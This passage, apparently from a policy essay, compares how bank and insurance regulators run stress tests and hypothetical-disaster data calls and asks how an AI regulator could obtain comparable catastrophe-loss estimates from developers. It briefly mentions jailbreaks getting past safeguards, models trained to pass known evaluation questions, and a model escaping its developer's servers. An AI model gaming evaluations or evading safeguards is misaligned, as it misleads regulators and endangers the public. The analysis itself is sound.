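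In this example, better information would help most on the loss per success, which accounts for 70% of the squared spread, compared with 20% for the chance of success and under 10% for the number of attempts. The developer probably also knows least about the loss, so it would make sense for the regulator to get a loss curve from insurers or the power industry and give every developer the same one.

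Overconfidence about the loss would also greatly affect the estimate. If the experts' $20 billion is really an 80th percentile, as in the ice sheet study, a lognormal with the same median has a 95th percentile of about $350 billion. With the other inputs unchanged, the 95th percentile for the expected annual loss then rises from $7.1 billion to about $96 billion. This correction is crude, but it shows that readers should not be very reassured by the original figure.

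### Bad luck and bad estimates

Most years would have no loss, even though the expected annual loss is $0.2 billion. At the central values there are 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 successful attacks a year on average, so the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. In the other 82% of years the loss is zero. This variation between years is due to chance and would remain even if the developer knew the true rate exactly. Including the developer's uncertainty about the rate raises the chance of at least one successful attack in the coming year to about 26%.

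Insurers describe a year's total loss with a compound Poisson process, which Carpenter and colleagues use as the starting point for their model of AI catastrophes:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of successful attacks in t years, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If these attacks happen at an average rate of λ per year, the probability of exactly n attacks is e^(−λt)(λt)ⁿ / n!, and the average total loss is λt times the average of Z. The basic model assumes that the rate stays constant, that each loss is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that the number of attacks is independent of their size. It also requires a distribution for the losses, and specifying one requires some idea of what could go wrong.

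The developer's range for the loss per successful attack could mean that it is unsure what attacks cost on average, or that it thinks some attacks cost $1 billion and others $20 billion. The calculation of the expected annual loss used the first reading. Under the second, one successful attack in twenty costs more than $20 billion, so the chance that a year's losses exceed $20 billion is about 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. Uncertainty about the rate roughly doubles this to 2%. A questionnaire should specify which reading developers should use.

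The calculation works because the loss distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls slowly as its size increases. A terrible year is therefore usually the result of one enormous loss rather than many ordinary ones. Suppose the developer's lognormal curve and an exponential curve, which Carpenter and colleagues give as a simple option, both have a 95th percentile of $20 billion. A successful attack costs more than $100 billion about once in 175 cases on the lognormal curve, but only once in 3.2 million on the exponential one. Two developers could report the same tail estimate and disagree this much about larger losses, which is a good reason to ask for a 99th percentile too.

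Heavy tails also make averages unreliable. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) found that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to have very heavy tails. His simulations showed that averages of such forecasts may never converge, however many the analyst includes.

Murray and colleagues simulate uncertainty about the inputs but not chance variation from year to year. Their 95th percentile is therefore a pessimistic estimate of the loss in an average year, not the loss in a bad year. They mention a remedy, in which an outer simulation draws the inputs and an inner one draws a year's events given those inputs, but they left it out to keep the method simple. They also fit curves with an upper limit, which caps the simulated losses. They acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when the tail is heavy, and recommend modeling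 the tail separately.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the largest application of this method. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, it estimates the annual damage without AI, using police data, security companies' reports and case studies. It then estimates how the damage would change as AI models become able to solve harder tasks on two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

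The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make estimates under the IDEA protocol, and nine agreed. Typically, the experts were given the hardest test task that an AI model could reliably solve, and they estimated how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete one step of an attack. They covered only one of the nine risk models, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert still had to estimate ten inputs at five levels of AI capability, or 50 estimates per round, each with a range and a written reason.

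The researchers couldn't repeat this eight more times, so for the other attacks they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the results for implausible figures. On the ransomware model, where both the human experts and Claude gave estimates, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, and the human estimate of how much AI raised the total risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's.

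The human experts and the AI estimator also disagreed about the tail. The experts' distributions developed heavier tails as the imagined AI model became more capable, which makes sense because nobody had seen such a model in action. The AI estimator's answers had no such pattern. It produced the figures for eight of the nine attacks, yet it seems weakest at estimating the tail, which is what a severe-case estimate needs.

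In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. It fell in the other two, which cover ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools could mislead attackers and slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than those in the no-AI estimate, and this alone lowers the mean, as a smaller σ would in the power company example. At least part of the apparent benefit is therefore an artifact of the shape of the ranges.

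The human answers also had problems. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the no-AI figure on the same form, and another expert gave identical answers at every level of AI capability. But when Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one of their reviewers, he objected to all three.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. The numbers are also out of date, since they describe AI models more than a year old. The structure of the risk models is more useful. For example, the risk models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and they suggest multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. The developer has the best evidence about this chance, so a regulator could take the rest of the risk model as given and ask the developer only for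 that factor.

### A human-caused epidemic

For biological risk, the main study skipped the steps and asked directly for the final probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) carried out, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. So did 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. They then gave new estimates under various assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026 and which safeguards were in place. The median expert's answers included these:

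| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove about nine tenths of the increase in the last two rows. They include protections against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and a legal requirement that synthetic DNA sellers screen customers and orders. AI developers control only the first, so a developer shouldn't credit its own safeguards with the whole reduction.

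Each answer is also only one point on an exceedance curve. Two experts who both say 0.3% may disagree widely about the chance of 10 million deaths. A tail estimate would have required survey questions about several death tolls.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already reached that level in April 2025. By the experts' own predictions, their median forecast should then have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed a different group of 77 forecasters later that year, using a slightly broader definition of the disaster, the median was still 0.3%. The second group may have disagreed with the first, or may not have known about the test. Still, a regulator should be wary of assuming that experts will change their minds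 as they predict.

The median also hid wide disagreement. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the middle half of the second group's answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

This second survey accompanied an experiment that tested one step on the path to harm. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, and let a randomly chosen half of them use AI models as well as the internet. The forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group to complete the three core tasks. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). Virologists were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 40% and 30%. Superforecasters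 were the closest, at 16% and 8%, though the groups of forecasters were too small to be certain that superforecasters were better.

So forecasters underestimated how soon high test scores would come and were too quick to expect practical help. Errors like these can partly cancel, so the final probability may look reasonable even though two of the steps behind it are wrong. A regulator who sees the steps might catch those errors.

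AI may still help novices, despite the trial's result. So few people finished that the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to raising it 2.6 times. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others. The trial also tested only AI models from mid-2025.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers moved closer together. Parry and colleagues suggest that the trial and seeing each other's forecasts built consensus, but seeing each other's forecasts could produce agreement without making anyone more accurate.

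The forecasters also said how the results of a future trial would change their estimates. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the others, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A regulator could collect such answers from developers before a test, then check whether their estimates actually change afterward.

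## How do bank supervisors make firms' answers comparable?

Bank supervisors make answers comparable by taking decisions away from the banks. The US Federal Reserve makes nearly all the decisions in its annual top-down test, collecting data from each bank and calculating the bank's losses with the Fed's own models. European banks calculate their own losses in a bottom-up test, but they have to follow a rulebook of more than 200 pages. Each decision a supervisor takes over removes one reason for two banks' answers to differ, but usually also hides something about the banks.

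### One American test, from scenario to result

The Federal Reserve (2026) built its 2026 test around a severe global recession. In the scenario, which it finalized in February, US unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. The 32 participating banks supplied data on their finances and risks, mostly through regulatory reports they already file. The Fed's models projected each bank's losses, revenue and capital for nine quarters from the end of 2025. The Fed published each bank's results by name on June 24.

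According to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*, the banks would lose about $708 billion. Their combined core capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, well above the regulatory minimum of 4.5%. Individual results varied much more:

| Bank | Capital ratio at the start | Lowest ratio in the test | Loss rate on all loans | Loss rate on credit cards |
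|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | 14.3% | 11.0% | 17.1% | 21.8% |
| First Citizens | 11.2% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 17.4% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 14.6% | 12.6% | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Charles Schwab | 30.4% | 32.2% | 0.7% | none |

Supervisors applied the same recession and the same models to all four banks, so the gaps between their results come from their businesses. Across the 32 banks, the models project losses of 17.1% on credit cards but only 1.5% on ordinary mortgages, and Capital One is a big card lender. If each bank had used its own model, the steep fall at First Citizens might only have meant that its economists were more pessimistic than JPMorgan's.

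A single model can also make banks look more alike than they are. Ten of the 25 banks with credit card losses have the same card loss rate, 17.4%. They include PNC, a large retail bank, and the US arm of UBS, a Swiss wealth manager. These two banks' card customers are probably not equally likely to default. Most of the ten presumably got a standard rate because their card business is small or the Fed lacks detailed data on it.

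Any mistake in the Fed's model affects every bank at once. Over the nine quarters, the Fed projects that the banks will earn $719 billion after expenses, almost exactly offsetting their $718 billion in loan provisions and other losses. If actual earnings were 10% lower than projected, the banks would have $72 billion less before tax, or about 0.6% of their risk-weighted assets. For comparison, the whole recession lowers their capital ratio by 1.6 percentage points at its worst. The projected earnings are so high partly because the model projects higher recession earnings for banks whose interest income has recently been strong. If this is wrong, comparing the banks with each other won't reveal the error, because it makes most of them look stronger.

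The common scenario similarly leaves out some risks. Interest rates fall in the 2026 scenario, which raises the value of bonds and gives the largest banks about $43 billion in paper gains. The test therefore can't show which bank would suffer most if rates rose. The Fed's main scenario for 2023 also had falling rates, and that spring several US banks failed, partly because rising rates had cut the value of their bonds. Tarullo counts the reliance on one severe scenario among the test's main technical weaknesses.

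### The European rulebook

In the European Union, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the financial system, writes the severe scenario with the European Central Bank (ECB). The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes the method and the templates. The banks calculate their results, and the ECB and national supervisors check them. The EBA (2025) reported that under the 2025 scenario, 64 banks from 17 countries would lose €547 billion, and their combined capital ratio would fall by 3.7 percentage points to 12%. These results don't show whether European banks are more fragile than American ones, because the two tests use different recessions, periods and rules.

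The EBA's *2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026), a draft of the rules for the next round, leaves the banks little freedom. They all enter their figures in the same templates, which split loans by country, by type of borrower and by how close the borrower is to default. They start from their accounts at the end of 2026, project the same three years and apply the same simplified tax rate of 30%. A recent merger can make a bank's past accounts misleading, so the bank may adjust them, but only if the merger changed its total assets by more than 12.5%.

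The templates stop two banks from getting different results just because they sort the same loan into different categories. But the results mostly omit any risk that has no place in the template. The EBA's rules generally leave out banks' insurance businesses, for example, and the ECB's *2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025) acknowledges that the test covered cyberattacks only to a limited extent.

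The banks must also assume that their balance sheets stay the same. They assume that each maturing loan is replaced with a similar one, and they can't count new capital, changes to their mix of business or the agreed but uncompleted sale of a subsidiary. This prevents a bank from improving its result by promising to lend less in a crisis. According to Tarullo, the Fed accepted such promises until 2014.

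In a real crisis, though, banks would lend less. In *Stress testing at the ECB*, the ECB's vice-president, de Guindos (2025), describes a simulation of this. Cutting lending improved the banks' capital ratios somewhat, but the economy shrank by about 2 percentage points more over three years. A test with fixed balance sheets misses this damage because the banks' own reactions cause it.

The rules also set limits where a bank might be too optimistic. In the severe scenario, net interest income (interest earned minus interest paid) can't rise. Income from trading clients can't exceed 80% of its average over the past three years. Once a loan has gone bad, the bank must treat it as bad until the end of the test. Banks with large trading businesses must assume that between two and five of the most vulnerable among their 40 largest counterparties default.

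These caps and floors stop an optimistic bank from reporting an implausibly good result, but they can also hide the strength of a bank that would do well. Some trading desks earn more when markets are in turmoil. Under the 80% cap, a bank with such a desk can report the same result as a bank that was merely optimistic. When many banks hit a cap, the published figures reflect the rules more than the differences between banks.

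### When the supervisor disagrees

European banks still use their own models for most loan losses, and supervisors often disagree with the results. In 2025 the ECB tested 96 banks, including 51 of the 64 in the EBA's exercise. The banks first calculated that the severe scenario would lower their combined capital ratio by 3.08 percentage points, which was 22% below the 3.96 points reached after the supervisors' review. The 22% is a net figure for all the banks together, so the corrections at some banks may have been much larger.

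The recession was hypothetical, so nobody can check whether the final figure is closer to the truth. Optimism is one explanation for the gap. De Guindos and Elderson (2025), in *Why prudent projections are the backbone of sound stress testing*, write that banks have an incentive to report small losses because the results influence how much capital they must hold and how investors see them. But some of the gap could come from poor data, since the ECB found that many banks still had weak systems for collecting and reporting risk information.

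Supervisors look for suspicious figures by comparing each bank with its peers and with the ECB's own top-down models. If a bank expects to lose half as much on Spanish mortgages as its competitors do, it may have safer borrowers or more optimistic assumptions, and the supervisor can ask for evidence. Comparison with peers is less useful when all the banks make the same mistake, and it can push an unusual bank toward a more typical answer. An independent model can catch a shared mistake only if the supervisors haven't made the same one.

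For the 2025 test, the ECB made banks submit their credit risk data before they saw its benchmarks, which were the ECB's own projections for the same quantities. A bank that saw the benchmarks first could choose figures just good enough to avoid questions. Banks whose projections still looked too optimistic faced extra scrutiny, including supervisor visits in some cases.

Banks dislike this process. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025) wrote that the ECB has a view of each bank's result in advance and uses its review to reach that result, whatever the bank's own models show. If that is right, the European exercise is partly a top-down test in which the banks do much of the work. Supervisors could keep each bank's first answer alongside its final one, to preserve a record of the original disagreement despite the pressure to agree.

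De Guindos considers bottom-up tests more detailed and precise, and top-down tests cheaper, more flexible and less open to tactical behavior by banks. The European test has been moving toward the American one, with supervisors taking over the projections of fee income in 2023 and most projections of interest income in 2025. Still, a supervisor who does all the calculations learns little about whether a bank understands its own risks. Judge notes that US banks also have to run their own stress tests, from which supervisors learn something about the quality of the banks' risk management.

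### A climate test with little history

Bank supervisors have decades of data on recessions and loan losses. The Bank of England tried a similar exercise for climate change, a risk with much less historical data. Its *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) describes how the largest UK banks and insurers estimated the effect of climate change on their businesses under three 30-year scenarios. Governments acted early to limit warming in the first, acted late in the second, and took no additional action in the third.

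The firms calculated their own results. The exercise was exploratory, so it didn't set capital requirements. The Bank published only combined results, so readers can't see how much the firms' answers differed, which would be the most useful information for judging whether the method works.

Banks' estimates are likely to differ widely. The Bank of England called the loss projections uncertain, said that scenario analysis was "still in its infancy" and pointed to several notable gaps in the data. According to *Results from the BoE Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario*, a summary by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, banks struggled to measure their climate risk accurately and few had built their own models. A bank that reported twice the losses of another might have had riskier borrowers, or might have filled a gap in its data with a more pessimistic guess.

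The long horizon makes this worse. Suppose two banks start with the same annual climate losses, but one assumes they will grow by 2% a year and the other assumes 5%. The second bank's estimate is only 9% higher after three years but 2.4 times as high after 30, although both banks followed the same instructions.

The lack of direct consequences had mixed effects, I'd guess even for the most conscientious firms.

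A firm whose capital isn't at stake has less reason to slant its answer and can more easily admit that it doesn't know. It also has less reason to put its best people on the work. According to the Bank's slides, the exercise had already helped improve firms' data and modeling, which was one of its aims.

The EBA plans to add a climate module to the regular European stress test in 2027, with common scenarios, templates and assumptions about how much insurance would pay out. The ECB has also estimated climate losses with its own models. De Guindos reports that the transition to a green economy would add about 0.7 percentage points to banks' projected credit losses in the severe scenario, and flooding a similar amount. An exploratory round can help a regulator find out which assumptions it needs to set for all firms before it asks for figures that have consequences.

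### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator could copy most of the procedure, although every device would be harder to use:

| Device | Possible AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Common scenario | The same attack, or the same pace of AI progress, for every developer | It may miss the weak point of a developer with different products |
| Common template | Shared definitions of an incident, an attempt and the time to detection | Companies keep different records |
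| Fixed balance sheet | Models and safeguards as they stood on a set date | A new model can make the answer out of date within months |
| Caps and floors | A limit on how much protection a developer may credit to a safeguard | It can hide a safeguard that really is better |
| Supervisor's challenge | Examiners who inspect logs, test results and code | Few people outside the companies have the skills and access |
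| Peer comparison | Each developer's figures next to the others' | There are only a handful of developers, and they may share mistakes |
| Independent model | The regulator's own model of attacks and damage | There are no past AI catastrophes to fit it to |

Suppose two developers each expect 10,000 serious attempts to misuse their models. One says its safeguards stop 99.9% of them and the other says 95%, so 10 attempts get through at the first company and 500 at the second. The regulator decides that the available tests can't support any figure above 98% and caps estimates there. The first developer must now assume that 200 attempts get through, and the gap between the companies shrinks from a factor of 50 to 2.5. The cap corrects the first developer's figure if it was exaggerated, but if its safeguards really are that good, the cap hides most of their advantage and weakens the company's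 incentive to improve them.

The assumption of a fixed balance sheet is the hardest to apply to AI developers. Banks can reasonably be assumed to keep making the same kinds of loans for three years, as a simplification. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in that period, and the new models are a large part of the risk. It seems better for the regulator to specify how the developer changes, for example by telling every developer to assume that in a year it will have a model with stated abilities but only today's safeguards.

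A bigger problem is that developers have no common unit of harm. A bank's losses on mortgages, shares and fraud are all measured in money and all reduce the same capital ratio. An AI scenario might end in deaths, stolen data or a model running on servers its developer doesn't control. Converting everything into dollars can obscure how much harm each developer expects. If two developers both expect 1,000 deaths, but one values a life at $2 million and the other at $10 million, they will report $2 billion and $10 billion. The regulator could set one value for everyone, but it would probably learn more by asking for deaths, dollars and hours to detection separately and comparing developers on each measure.

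The capital ratio also helps a bank supervisor decide what to do about a bad result. As Judge explains, a bank that falls short usually has to pay out less to its shareholders and keep the money as capital. In Judge's view, government money helped make the 2009 test credible. That money also fixed the exact problem the test measured, a shortage of capital. Judge's paper, which Microsoft published in a series on lessons for AI testing, is difficult to apply to AI here because no fund can quickly repair a weak safeguard or recover a stolen model. An AI regulator would more likely need the power to restrict a model's use or delay its release.

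The ECB shows banks the stress scenario but withholds its own benchmarks until they have submitted their answers. This looks like a sensible compromise for severe-case estimates, because a developer can't estimate the damage from a scenario it hasn't read. The case for keeping details secret is stronger for tests of a model, since a developer that knew an evaluator's exact questions could train its model to pass. Something similar happened in finance before 2008, when credit rating agencies advised banks on how to design securities that the agencies then rated. Many of those securities got top ratings and later collapsed.

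*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, goes furthest in copying bank regulation. The paper covers the systems that developers use internally. Developers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to groups of specialists who can prepare defenses. The paper also proposes three measures as counterparts to capital ratios: Effective Compute-at-Risk, Cumulative Red-Team Hours and an Alignment Robustness Score. Faster growth in capabilities would automatically trigger stronger safeguards, just as riskier assets require a bank to hold more capital.

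The advantage of the automatic trigger is that nobody has to win an argument during an emergency. But unlike a bank's capital, which absorbs losses whatever their cause, red-team hours only measure effort, and a developer could double them by repeating easy attacks. Bank regulators have had trouble getting reliable measures of risk even with good loss data. Banks' internal models gave such varied estimates that new rules will eventually require a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard method gives. Regulators have much less evidence for deciding how many red-team hours should offset a given increase in computing power.

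Automatic consequences also create pressure to keep a test predictable. Tarullo, who oversaw bank supervision at the Fed until 2017, thinks its stress test has become routine because banks lobby for stable requirements and agencies like regular procedures. He suspects this routine discouraged or delayed the use of stress testing early in the COVID-19 crisis. He reluctantly leans toward separating the test from minimum capital requirements, though he worries banks and the Fed would then take it less seriously. AI scenarios would have to change faster than banking ones, so an AI regulator has an even stronger reason to start with an exploratory exercise.

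The Bank of England plans a 2027 stress test of how financial firms respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It won't test the AI developers. In a survey by the Bank and another UK regulator, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Developers can say how soon their models could help someone carry out a given attack, and the exercise could supply part of what their estimates lack, such as banks' estimates of how long payments would stop afterward.

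## How do insurance regulators price disasters that have not happened?

When there are no past disasters to learn from, insurance regulators describe a hypothetical one in detail, and insurers work out what their existing policies would pay. This gives a usable estimate of the size of the loss but not of its likelihood. When British regulators also asked insurers how likely a cyber disaster was, the answers differed by a factor of about ten.

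### The Treasury's data call

The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and insurers then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. In response, Congress created a program in 2002 that requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and has the government share very large losses. The Treasury has run a mandatory data call for the program every year since 2017. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that there have been too few terrorist attacks for insurers to learn much from past claims, so each data call includes a question about a hypothetical attack.

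The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes the scenario. In 2026 insurers had from March 25 to May 15 to respond, with no extensions, according to the U.S. Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026). Large US insurers, foreign specialist insurers, and captive insurers (which companies set up to insure themselves) had to answer the scenario question. Small US insurers filled in a form without that question, and those with less than $10 million in relevant premiums were exempt from the data call.

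The 2026 scenario was the combined attack on the data centers of Ashburn, Virginia and a large cloud provider. The U.S. Treasury fixed many details that could have made insurers' answers differ. The hijacked plane explodes at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, 70 meters above a stated map coordinate, with the force of 10 tons of TNT. It damages eleven data centers and a substation, and 40% of the insured workers in the area die. Insurers must count the income that businesses lose while the cloud is down and allow for customers with working backups. They leave out ransoms, lawsuits and fines.

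Each insurer first reports its total loss, with separate figures for cyber policies and for property and workers' compensation. It then works out how much policyholders, the insurer itself, its reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government would each pay. An insurer's deductible under the program is 20% of its relevant premiums from the year before, and the government pays 80% of losses above that. An insurer that collected $2 billion in those premiums would have a deductible of $400 million. On a loss of $1 billion after the policyholders' share, the government would pay $480 million and the insurer $520 million, some of which it might recover from reinsurers.

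The insurers send their forms to a private data company, which passes the results to the Treasury in pooled or anonymous form. The Treasury then publishes totals for each type of insurer:

| Type of insurer | Share of relevant premiums | Projected loss | Part paid by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US insurers | 78% | $4.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Foreign specialists | 6% | $5.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
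| Captive insurers | 5% | $4.7 billion | $2.2 billion |

The Ashburn loss totals about $14.6 billion, almost nine tenths of it from cyber policies. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, came to only $1.5 billion. The government would pay about a third of the Ashburn loss and later recover 140% of its payments through surcharges on commercial policies.

Captive insurers collect 5% of the premiums but would bear almost a third of the loss, so a regulator who watched only the biggest insurers would miss much of the risk. But because the table pools results, nobody can use it to compare two companies. The large US insurers' $3.5 billion in cyber losses could be spread evenly, at about $60 million for each of the 57 that reported cyber business in the previous call, or one of them could bear a disastrous share. The Treasury itself may not know which company gave a strange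 answer, which would make it hard to challenge the figure the way the European Central Bank challenges banks' figures.

The total also combines different attacks, because each insurer picks its own worst-case cloud provider. One may assume that Amazon's cloud fails, while another assumes that Microsoft's does. This is a good way to find each insurer's weak point, but adding up the answers overstates the loss from one provider's failure.

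The insurers give no probability for the Ashburn attack. To estimate probabilities, the Treasury runs a commercial cyber model on artificial portfolios based on insurers' anonymous data. In one run, a ransomware worm spreads through a widely used operating system. The 61 insurers in the portfolio lose nothing at the 1-in-50-year level, $3.3 billion at the 1-in-100 level and $49 billion at the 1-in-1,000 level. Their average loss is $239 million a year. The model ran 10,000 simulations, so if each one covers a year, only about ten simulated years have losses above $49 billion. The probabilities also depend on the model's assumptions about attackers. The Treasury's report doesn't use the model to estimate how likely the Ashburn attack is.

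### Lloyd's and the British stress tests

Lloyd's of London, a market where groups called syndicates sell insurance, has used "realistic disaster scenarios" for decades. As in the Treasury's call, the syndicates estimate their losses from specified events. The scenarios include terrorism and cyberattacks, and 57 underwriting firms took part in 2023. Lloyd's shows that a market can run such an exercise on its own members and have some power to act on the results, because it also sets each syndicate's minimum capital.

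The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, went further than the Treasury in its 2022 test. It asked general insurers and Lloyd's syndicates to estimate their losses from three cyber scenarios and how often they would expect such events. If an insurer already had its own cyber scenario with a larger loss, the PRA asked for the details of that scenario too. An AI regulator could copy this approach, which keeps a common scenario but lets each company report a worse one.

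The results appear in a letter to insurers' chief executives, Gerken (2023), in *Insurance Stress Test 2022 feedback*:

| Scenario | Loss before reinsurance | Loss after reinsurance | How often, middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week-long cloud outage | £9.2 billion | £4.0 billion | Once in 50 to 475 years |
| Mass data theft | £6.9 billion | £3.3 billion | Once in 20 to 300 years |
| Widespread ransomware | £4.4 billion | £1.9 billion | Once in 20 to 160 years |

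Insurers' estimates of the annual probability of the cloud outage range from about 0.2% to 2%. If two insurers at opposite ends of this range each expected to lose £100 million in an outage, one would need to collect about £210,000 a year to cover it and the other £2 million. Half of the insurers gave estimates outside this range.

Gerken says such differences are not unusual for a fairly new product. She encourages the market to develop more consensus, because insurers that disagree this much about a risk may hold very different amounts of capital against it. The insurers also divided the losses differently among business interruption, ransoms and other costs, which Gerken attributes to differences in what their policies cover and in how well they can model the losses.

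Some insurers could name the cloud provider for only a quarter of their standalone cyber policies, and some of those names seem to have come from a modeling company's market shares instead of the insurer's own records. An insurer that doesn't know which customers use which cloud can only guess what an outage would cost.

I'd be wary of treating consensus as the solution. Most of the insurers used at least one outside model, and they most often cited the same three. If they all switched to one model, their answers would agree much more closely but would not necessarily be more accurate. A regulator who sees answers ranging from 50 to 475 years at least has a reason not to rely on any single figure.

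The PRA tried a different format in May 2026. Over about three weeks, it sent insurers six updates on a hypothetical series of disasters, including a hurricane, an earthquake, a market crash and a cyberattack on a supply chain. Insurers had to respond to each update as it arrived, then submit their final figures by July 31. This kind of live test lets the regulator see whether a company can produce an estimate while the facts are still changing, which would be useful to know about an AI developer.

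The 25 insurers kept the capital they needed, but they depended heavily on reinsurance and on support from their parent groups (Business Quarter, *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies*, 2026). *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the PRA again found weaknesses in cyber data. Even a live test doesn't guarantee independent answers. After each update, the modeling company Moody's sent its clients guidance on how to model the events (Lister, *Final inject completes the PRA DyGIST exercise*, 2026).

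The Prudential Regulation Authority planned to publish only pooled findings from this test, although it had published life insurers' results by name in 2025. Its 2022 letter took an approach between naming insurers and giving only totals. It published the range of answers, which showed outsiders how much the insurers disagreed without identifying any of them. This would work less well for AI, because a range based on four or five developers might reveal which developer gave which answer.

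### A data call for AI

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government run a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risk. *Dark Speculation*, co-written by Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor of government, sets out the theory behind the idea. Insurers would again estimate the losses, so the proposal would not by itself produce any estimates from developers.

Carpenter and colleagues expect some benefits that *Dark Speculation* also describes, such as ideas for countermeasures and a skeptical check on the scenario writers. They add that insurers have actuaries who estimate losses every day with money at stake, that ordinary war games have no such experts, and that both sides would improve with practice.

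The terrorism program spends an estimated $4 million to $7 million a year. This is very cheap for a government program, though the U.S. Treasury estimates that a large insurer also needs about 90 hours to fill in the form. An AI version would probably cost more at first, because there is no standard model of an AI disaster and officials would need technical help to write one.

They also report a response rate of 90% or more. For 2026, the U.S. Treasury reports response rates, measured by premiums, of at least 99.7% for large US insurers and at least 74.1% for small ones, down from 86.4% the year before. Small insurers don't get the scenario question, so their low rate matters little here. The high rate for large insurers is good evidence that companies will answer a hypothetical question when the law requires it, but it isn't evidence that the answers are accurate.

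Carpenter and colleagues write that the program checks its catastrophe estimates every year against similar estimates from the states. The Treasury describes a narrower check in detail, which compares the premiums in the data call with those that insurers report to state regulators. This can catch an insurer that misreports its business, but not one that misjudges its losses from an attack. No real attack has tested the estimates either, because the government has never certified an act of terrorism under the program.

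### Global and cascading harm

The Ashburn attack happens in one country, and the cloud is back within a week. An AI disaster could be global, and one failure could lead to others. Carpenter and colleagues raise this objection and reply that insurers already have to think about similar harms that don't involve AI, that we can't know what is feasible until somebody tries, and that any other policy for frontier AI would have to scale up as well.

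The first reply is convincing for a large cyberattack, since a hospital without working computers has much the same losses whoever wrote the malware. It is less convincing for a chain of disasters. Suppose a cloud outage and a payment system failure each have a 1% chance in a given year. If they are independent, both happen in the same year once in 10,000 years. If the outage causes the payment failure half the time, both happen once in 200 years. The regulator could not learn this from two separate data calls, even if insurers priced each event perfectly. It would have to ask about the combination, as the Treasury did on a small scale when it paired the plane with the malware.

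Insurers would also miss most of the damage, because much of it is uninsured. The *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment to the Treasury from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cites an official estimate that cyberattacks cost the US economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. US cyber insurance claims came to about $3 billion in 2023. For the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, the Treasury cites estimates of $4 billion in economic losses and $60 million in insured losses. Going by these figures, total losses could be anywhere from 19 to 67 times insured losses, which is too wide a range to be much help.

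Reinsurance might also fail when insurers need it most. FDD points out that three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers and three companies dominate cloud infrastructure. One flaw, perhaps found by an AI model, could therefore produce claims from thousands of customers at once, and reinsurers can't spread this risk any better than insurers can. Reinsurers paid more than half the losses in the British cyber scenarios, so an AI scenario should cover what happens if reinsurers can't pay.

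### Insurers that exclude AI

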